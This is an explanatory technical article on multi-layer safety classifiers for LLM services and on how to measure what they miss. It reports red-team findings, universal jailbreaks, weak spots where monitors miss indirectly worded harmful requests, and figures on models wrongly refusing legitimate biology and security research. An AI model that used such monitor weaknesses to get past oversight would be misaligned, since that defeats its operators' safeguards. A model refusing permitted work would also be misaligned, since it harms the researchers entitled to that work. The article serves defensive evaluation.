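These calculations ignore some differences between the rounds of testing. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the probe cascade protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the model matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the two cascades, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. Those changes probably helped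 the red-teamers, so the cascades may be more robust than the table suggests.

Even the number of attempts depends partly on the filter, because the team counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They did this to exclude people who were using their access for something else.

Anthropic also emphasizes that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions, in 198,000 attempts on the probe cascade. The 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers produced four. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average and none about a third of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement.

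Participants in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the two-model cascade either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The times attackers needed are also hard to compare. The only vulnerability they found in the probe cascade took 30 hours, which the paper presents as the longest minimum for any system. The minimum tends to be shorter when attackers find more vulnerabilities, so this comparison favors a system with only one. The average for the two-model cascade was 33 hours.

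During development and testing, the team found that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through, regardless of the classifiers' accuracy. They recommend testing the whole service end to end, because a configuration error can keep a classifier from running.

### OpenAI's filter by topic

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and use other tools. Its system card, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes a two-layer check. A fast classifier first decides only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the content with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. The two layers cover users' messages, calls to outside tools and the final reply.

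| Detector | Question it answers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Does this give substantial help with a biological threat? | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80% for the whole cascade. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI tested the topic classifier on content resembling ordinary traffic and the monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Recall on plainly worded harmful requests is probably higher. OpenAI chose thresholds that favor recall over precision and acknowledges that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

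Missing one harmful message is less serious if an attacker needs many answers. OpenAI expects anyone trying to build a biological weapon to need repeated help over weeks or months. If each of five requests independently had a 20% chance of getting past the filter, all five would get through about once in 3,000 tries. Flagged messages can also lead to human review and a ban.

With a universal jailbreak, those chances are far from independent, because a method that works once is likely to work again. Both companies therefore concentrate on finding these jailbreaks. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities.

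OpenAI used the same two detectors for GPT-5 a month later without testing them again. Its GPT-5 system card does include results from outside attackers, who made 28,367 attempts on the testing platform Gray Swan to get help with biological weapons from the model and submitted 277 apparent successes. OpenAI grouped these into six kinds of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. That is a good result, but examples of the same kind are likely to succeed or fail together, so the review is closer to six independent tests than to 58.

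Another group, FAR.AI, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 and found a possible way past the monitoring, although it made the model's answers much worse.

### Topic or suspected misuse?

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first layer detects a subject, while theirs detects attempted misuse. A subject is easier to detect because a classifier can recognize a question about a virus as biology without identifying why someone asked it. A subject classifier can therefore catch nearly all harmful biology requests without recognizing harm. It also escalates acceptable biology questions, but the reasoning monitor can clear them.

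However, the escalation rate depends on what users discuss. If 3% of messages are about biology, a classifier with OpenAI's published recall and precision escalates 0.03 × 0.96 / 0.737, or 3.9%, of all messages. In a service for biologists where 80% of messages are about biology, it would escalate at least 77%, and the cascade would save little. A layer that looks for misuse could clear most of those messages, but a small model would have to make that harder judgment.

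Filtering by topic therefore works best when the dangerous subject is a small and distinct part of the traffic. Biology is such a subject on a general chatbot, but cybersecurity fits less well because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which is a common use.

### OpenAI's current filters

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger version of the same arrangement, which now covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. Several topic classifiers, some of them probes, check every conversation. If any of them flags the content, it goes to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Escalating on a single flag raises recall but sends more content to the reasoning model.

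For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added probes that check the model's activations for signs of an imminent harmful reply. When a probe flags something, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either continues the reply or ends it. OpenAI introduced this system with GPT-5.6 and trains the probes separately for each model.

OpenAI also gives accounts it considers risky a version of the model that refuses more requests. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole application.

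### False alarms on legitimate research

SecureBio, an outside organization, tested Astra's safeguards with biology requests that it had labeled in advance as harmful or benign.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards missed about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many benign ones. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, these rates would produce 167 more correct refusals and about 37,000 more wrong ones per million requests, or roughly 220 wrong refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. The ratio could be lower in practice if SecureBio's benign requests were harder to classify than everyday ones.

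These figures cover the model and its filters together, and they count evasive answers as well as blocks. Some of the increase probably comes from the model itself. OpenAI tested the models without filters and found that wrongful refusals of benign biology requests rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra.

Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all traffic, so it isn't comparable with the 4.7%. Most people never ask about dangerous biology, so the overall rate can be low even when the rate for biology researchers is high. If these researchers sent one query in 1,000 and received half of all refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that a quarter of their queries were refused.

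*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how high the rate can be on specialized work. In its test, language models had to screen 200 stand-ins for biological sequences, half representing toxins and half harmless. Of the 100 harmless ones, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The published counts don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter, so they don't measure Anthropic's cascade alone. Still, they show that a researcher can meet far more refusals than average, even when the task is itself a safety check.

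In cybersecurity, OpenAI deliberately blocks some legitimate work unless the user has been approved. Tests on defensive tasks compared the standard safeguards with Daybreak Blue, an access level for approved defenders. When the task involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a security flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to test their own defenses, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

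Most of these refusals follow from OpenAI's policy and aren't classifier errors. Defenders and attackers can send the same request, so checking who the user is adds information that no text classifier has. OpenAI has a similar program for biology and limits GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, to vetted scientists, institutes and government partners. The approach works less well for students and independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

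OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no direct connection to cybersecurity, but it doesn't say how often.

### Off-purpose filters in use

Public results for off-purpose filters are more limited. Chua and colleagues give no error rates from the Singapore agency's internal use of its filter. Bakulin and colleagues report live results from a medical chat service, but their filter mainly checks the assistant's replies, so the results may not apply to a filter on users' messages.

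Operators could measure their off-purpose filters much more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI can measure their filters for weapons requests, because off-purpose messages are far more common. If 5% of a chatbot's messages are off-purpose, a random sample of 600 contains about 30 of them and 570 acceptable ones. One person could label that many in a day or two, which would be enough to roughly estimate both recall and the false positive rate.

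## How can a team find out what its cascade misses?

A random sample of 600 messages may be enough to assess an off-purpose filter, but harmful messages are usually too rare to assess this way. Reviewers also tend to read only the messages the cascade flagged, which shows them how many flags were right but not what the cascade missed. A team can find some misses by choosing which allowed messages to read, and can estimate others by testing the cascade on unfamiliar attacks. Harmful messages that an early layer confidently scored as acceptable are the hardest to find.

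### Why a random sample finds almost nothing

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ran a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic, but it found only a third of all the toxic comments. Someone who read only the removed comments could have worked out the 58% figure, but not the share of toxic comments the filter missed.

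The two-layer cascade in the million-message example misses 14.5 harmful messages on average. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain 0.145 of these on average, and 87% of such samples would contain none. A team that found none could be 95% confident only that the cascade misses fewer than about 300 harmful messages per million. Since the cascade catches about 85, its recall could still be as low as 22%.

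To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a team needs a random sample that contains about 96 of them. At this rate, the team would have to read 6.6 million messages.

A published miss rate also needs a clear denominator. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's live filter has a "false-allow rate" below 2%. If that is a share of unacceptable messages, the filter catches more than 98% of them. But if it is a share of allowed messages, a filter that blocked nothing would also have a rate below 2% on any service where fewer than 2% of messages are unacceptable.

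### Reading the messages most likely to be misses

A team can read more messages from the groups where misses are likely, then correct for having done so. If message i had a probability pᵢ of being in the sample, and yᵢ is 1 when a reviewer judges it harmful and 0 otherwise,

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

If reviewers read one message in five from a group, each miss they find there therefore counts as five. In the example, the second layer cleared 9.5 of the missed messages and the first layer allowed the other 5. Suppose 3 of those 5 scored just below the first layer's threshold.

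| Unflagged messages | Number | Misses | Share read | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the second layer | 9,800 | 9.5 | 1 in 2 | 4.75 |
| Just below the first layer's threshold | 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 5 | 0.6 |
| Well below the first layer's threshold | 970,000 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |

Reviewers read about 9,900 messages and find 5.35 misses on average, 37 times as many as they would find in a random sample of 10,000. One day's estimate is still rough, but if the service receives a million messages a day, a month of samples would let the team estimate the misses in the first two groups to within about 15%.

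The third group contains the confident errors. On 499 days out of 500, reviewers find neither of its two misses, so the estimate for that group is zero. On the remaining day they find one, which counts as 1,000 misses. The method is correct on average, but it nearly always underestimates the number of confident errors. This matters because most of GuardChain's misses on held-out sources were probably confident errors.

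Large platforms use similar methods. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Yi Liu, 2019) describes one for YouTube. Meta samples more heavily from parts of its service where violations are more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's daily system. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that low-scored items can still be drawn. Samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

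Relying too heavily on the risk score can widen the margin of error. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the margin by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times wider than with the unmodified score, because a few items then counted for far too much.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the samples, so the labeler's false positives matter. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items violate a policy and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the measured violations are false. In the cascade example, the same labeler would report about 1,000 false misses per million messages, against 14.5 real ones. People should therefore check every message that the model labels harmful, which would be about 15 a day in the sample above.

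### Looking for confident errors

To find the first layer's confident errors, a detector that makes different mistakes is more useful. The team can run an LLM judge on the messages that the first layer allowed, after users have received their replies, so the check adds no delay. If the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% on these messages, about one in 4,400 flagged messages will be a real miss, compared with one in 198,000 in a random sample of the allowed messages. At the prices given earlier, judging a million messages costs as little as $35, so most of the expense is reviewing the flags.

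A team can also test what a suspicious prompt does to the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, then checks whether the same jailbreak makes a model answer other questions known to be harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of attacks, while a text classifier retrained every week missed 0.2%. But the monitor found some new kinds of attack that the classifier had missed, so it is more useful for finding cases for reviewers than for replacing the classifier.

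### A test plan

Sampling measures performance on current traffic. A team also needs tests before launch, and for attacks that may not have reached its service yet.

**A team can hold out whole sources.** Fomin found an overall drop in ROC-AUC of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, but accuracy dropped much more on some collections. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B, though the two columns use partly different samples from each collection.

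| Collection | Other prompts from it used in training | Whole collection held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron consists entirely of acceptable emails, so every flagged email is a false positive, and the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The first column uses the collections' official test sets, so using an official test set does not prevent this problem.

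With K sources, a team trains K times and leaves out a different source each time. Setting aside several sources once requires less training, and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) does this with nine collections. Fomin warns that the test will understate the drop in performance in live use if the sources were built in similar ways, so it makes sense to hold out closely related sources together.

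**Reporting hard negatives separately** reveals errors that an average over ordinary messages would hide. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged 85 (36%) of 238 legitimate questions containing high-risk terms, such as questions about what counts as a crime.

A team can measure recall on known attacks and the false positive rate on acceptable live messages, then calculate precision at the service's actual base rate. Small differences in the false positive rate matter. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day at a rate of 1% and 750 at 1.5%. To confirm a rate below 0.02%, the rate of the example cascade, a team needs about 15,000 acceptable messages that it did not use to choose the threshold, with no false alarms among them.

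The team can put the same harmful request at different positions in inputs of different lengths, and spread it over several messages. Because the request stays the same, a drop in recall is more likely to come from the format.

A team needs to measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each language. The minimum of 29 harmful examples given earlier applies to each language, so a service in ten languages needs at least 290.

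**The team can remove one layer at a time.** It first runs every layer on every test input, including inputs the layer wouldn't normally receive, and saves the scores. It can then recalculate the cascade's verdicts without each layer in turn. In GuardChain, this test would probably have shown that the pattern rules caused many false alarms on familiar data. The comparison is fair only if the team adjusts the remaining thresholds to keep the false positive rate the same. Otherwise a layer can seem useful just because it flags more messages.

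### Does the filter catch what the model would answer?

A filter adds little by catching a request that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested 647 harmful requests, each worded in three ways from indirect to blunt. In eight tries at each version, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. The table shows each detector's recall on the indirect versions when set to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts.

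| Detector | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |

Every detector did worse on the more important requests. Karne attributes this to both the model and the detectors treating blunt wording as a sign of harm.

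Combining detectors helped little. Of 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153. The best pair of detectors missed 108, but its false positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the pair's apparent advantage came from flagging more messages.

Retraining helped more. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. This raised its recall on held-out answered requests from 24% to 89%, but false alarms on harmless questions with words like "kill" rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding acceptable prompts from OR-Bench as hard negatives to a simpler training set cut recall from 42% to 4%, apparently because the guard learned to classify indirect wording as safe. A team should therefore repeat its recall tests after training on hard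 negatives. The study covers only single English messages and few protected models.

### The model's refusals as a rival detector

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors with the models' own refusals. They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all reworded to make them harder to classify. For each model, they counted how many harmless prompts it refused, typically 24, or 4.5%. They set each monitor to flag the same number of harmless prompts, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitor flagged with how many the model refused.

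One monitor, Latent Guard, checks whether the model's activations are closer to their average for harmful prompts or their average for harmless ones. The activations come from either the end of the user's message or just before the reply. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of message | 23% |
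| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Two trained probes, end of message | 31% and 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
| Two embedding classifiers | 33% and 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Latent Guard worked better when applied just before the reply, but its scores there closely followed each model's decision to refuse. Among 38 versions of the activation monitors, every version that clearly outperformed the models' own refusals on the full set had scores that followed that decision closely. Such a monitor can recognize a near-refusal, but it is a poor independent check because it tends to miss requests that the model answers without coming close to refusing.

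The comparison probably undercounts refusals, because the researchers identified them by searching replies for listed phrases, which misses refusals worded in other ways. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The thresholds are also based on about 24 harmless prompts per model, and the tests didn't include attention probes or closed models.

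A filter no more accurate than the model's refusals can still be useful if it catches different requests. In this study, Llama Guard 3 flagged 19% of the harmful prompts that counted as answered, so adding it would raise the share of harmful prompts refused or flagged from 32% to about 45%. The share of harmless prompts blocked could also rise, from 4.5% to as much as 9%, and some of the additional harmful prompts caught would have received harmless replies anyway. A separate filter produces a score, so an operator can escalate uncertain cases or change the threshold without retraining the model.

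### Testing on live traffic without blocking anyone

In shadow deployment, the existing filter keeps making the decisions. Anthropic used this method for its probe cascade, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after offline tests and before release to a small share of traffic.

Shadow deployment is a good way to expose false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a live AI agent, with a rule that treats repeated text as a sign of made-up content. On the first day, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The team fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no flags in the 26-day trial that followed. This is good evidence about false alarms, but a monitor that can't flag anything would also have raised none, so a team also needs tests with known failures.

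A team can run a new filter in a shadow deployment, where it records its decisions without blocking anything while the old filter stays in use. Reviewers can then read the messages that only the new filter flags, which are either misses by the old filter or false alarms by the new one. Messages that only the old filter flags may be ones the new filter would miss. Reviewers still need a separate sample of the messages that both filters allow. A shadow deployment also can't show how people will reword their requests once the new filter starts blocking them.

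### Drift

A filter can miss a larger share of attacks after launch because attacks change. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

This worked because most attacks in the data changed gradually. If a detector confidently allows a new kind of attack, retraining it on its own verdicts reinforces the mistake. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector, and simulated part of the attack timeline from votes on a website. A team that retrains this way still needs some human labels, especially for messages that an independent detector flags.

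A team can detect changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of test messages. If their scores change, something in the cascade has changed, such as the version of an outside LLM judge. If their scores stay the same while scores on live messages change, the traffic has probably changed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a drift signal that needs no labels, and a maintenance process that retrains the classifier only when smaller repairs fail. Uber treats each new version of its filter as a configuration change that colleagues review, so its team can update the filter without redeploying the surrounding software.

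### What user appeals can show

Appeals mainly reveal false alarms, because people who got harmful help have no reason to complain. Reports from other people are also a weak guide to misses. Even on Pinterest, where many people can see the same post, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured rate of violations. In a private chat, there is often nobody else to report a violation.

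Successful appeals are a good source of hard negatives for testing and retraining. A team can't estimate the false positive rate from them, because many users rephrase or leave instead of appealing, and some may not know how to appeal in their language. The team should also review a random sample of all blocked messages.
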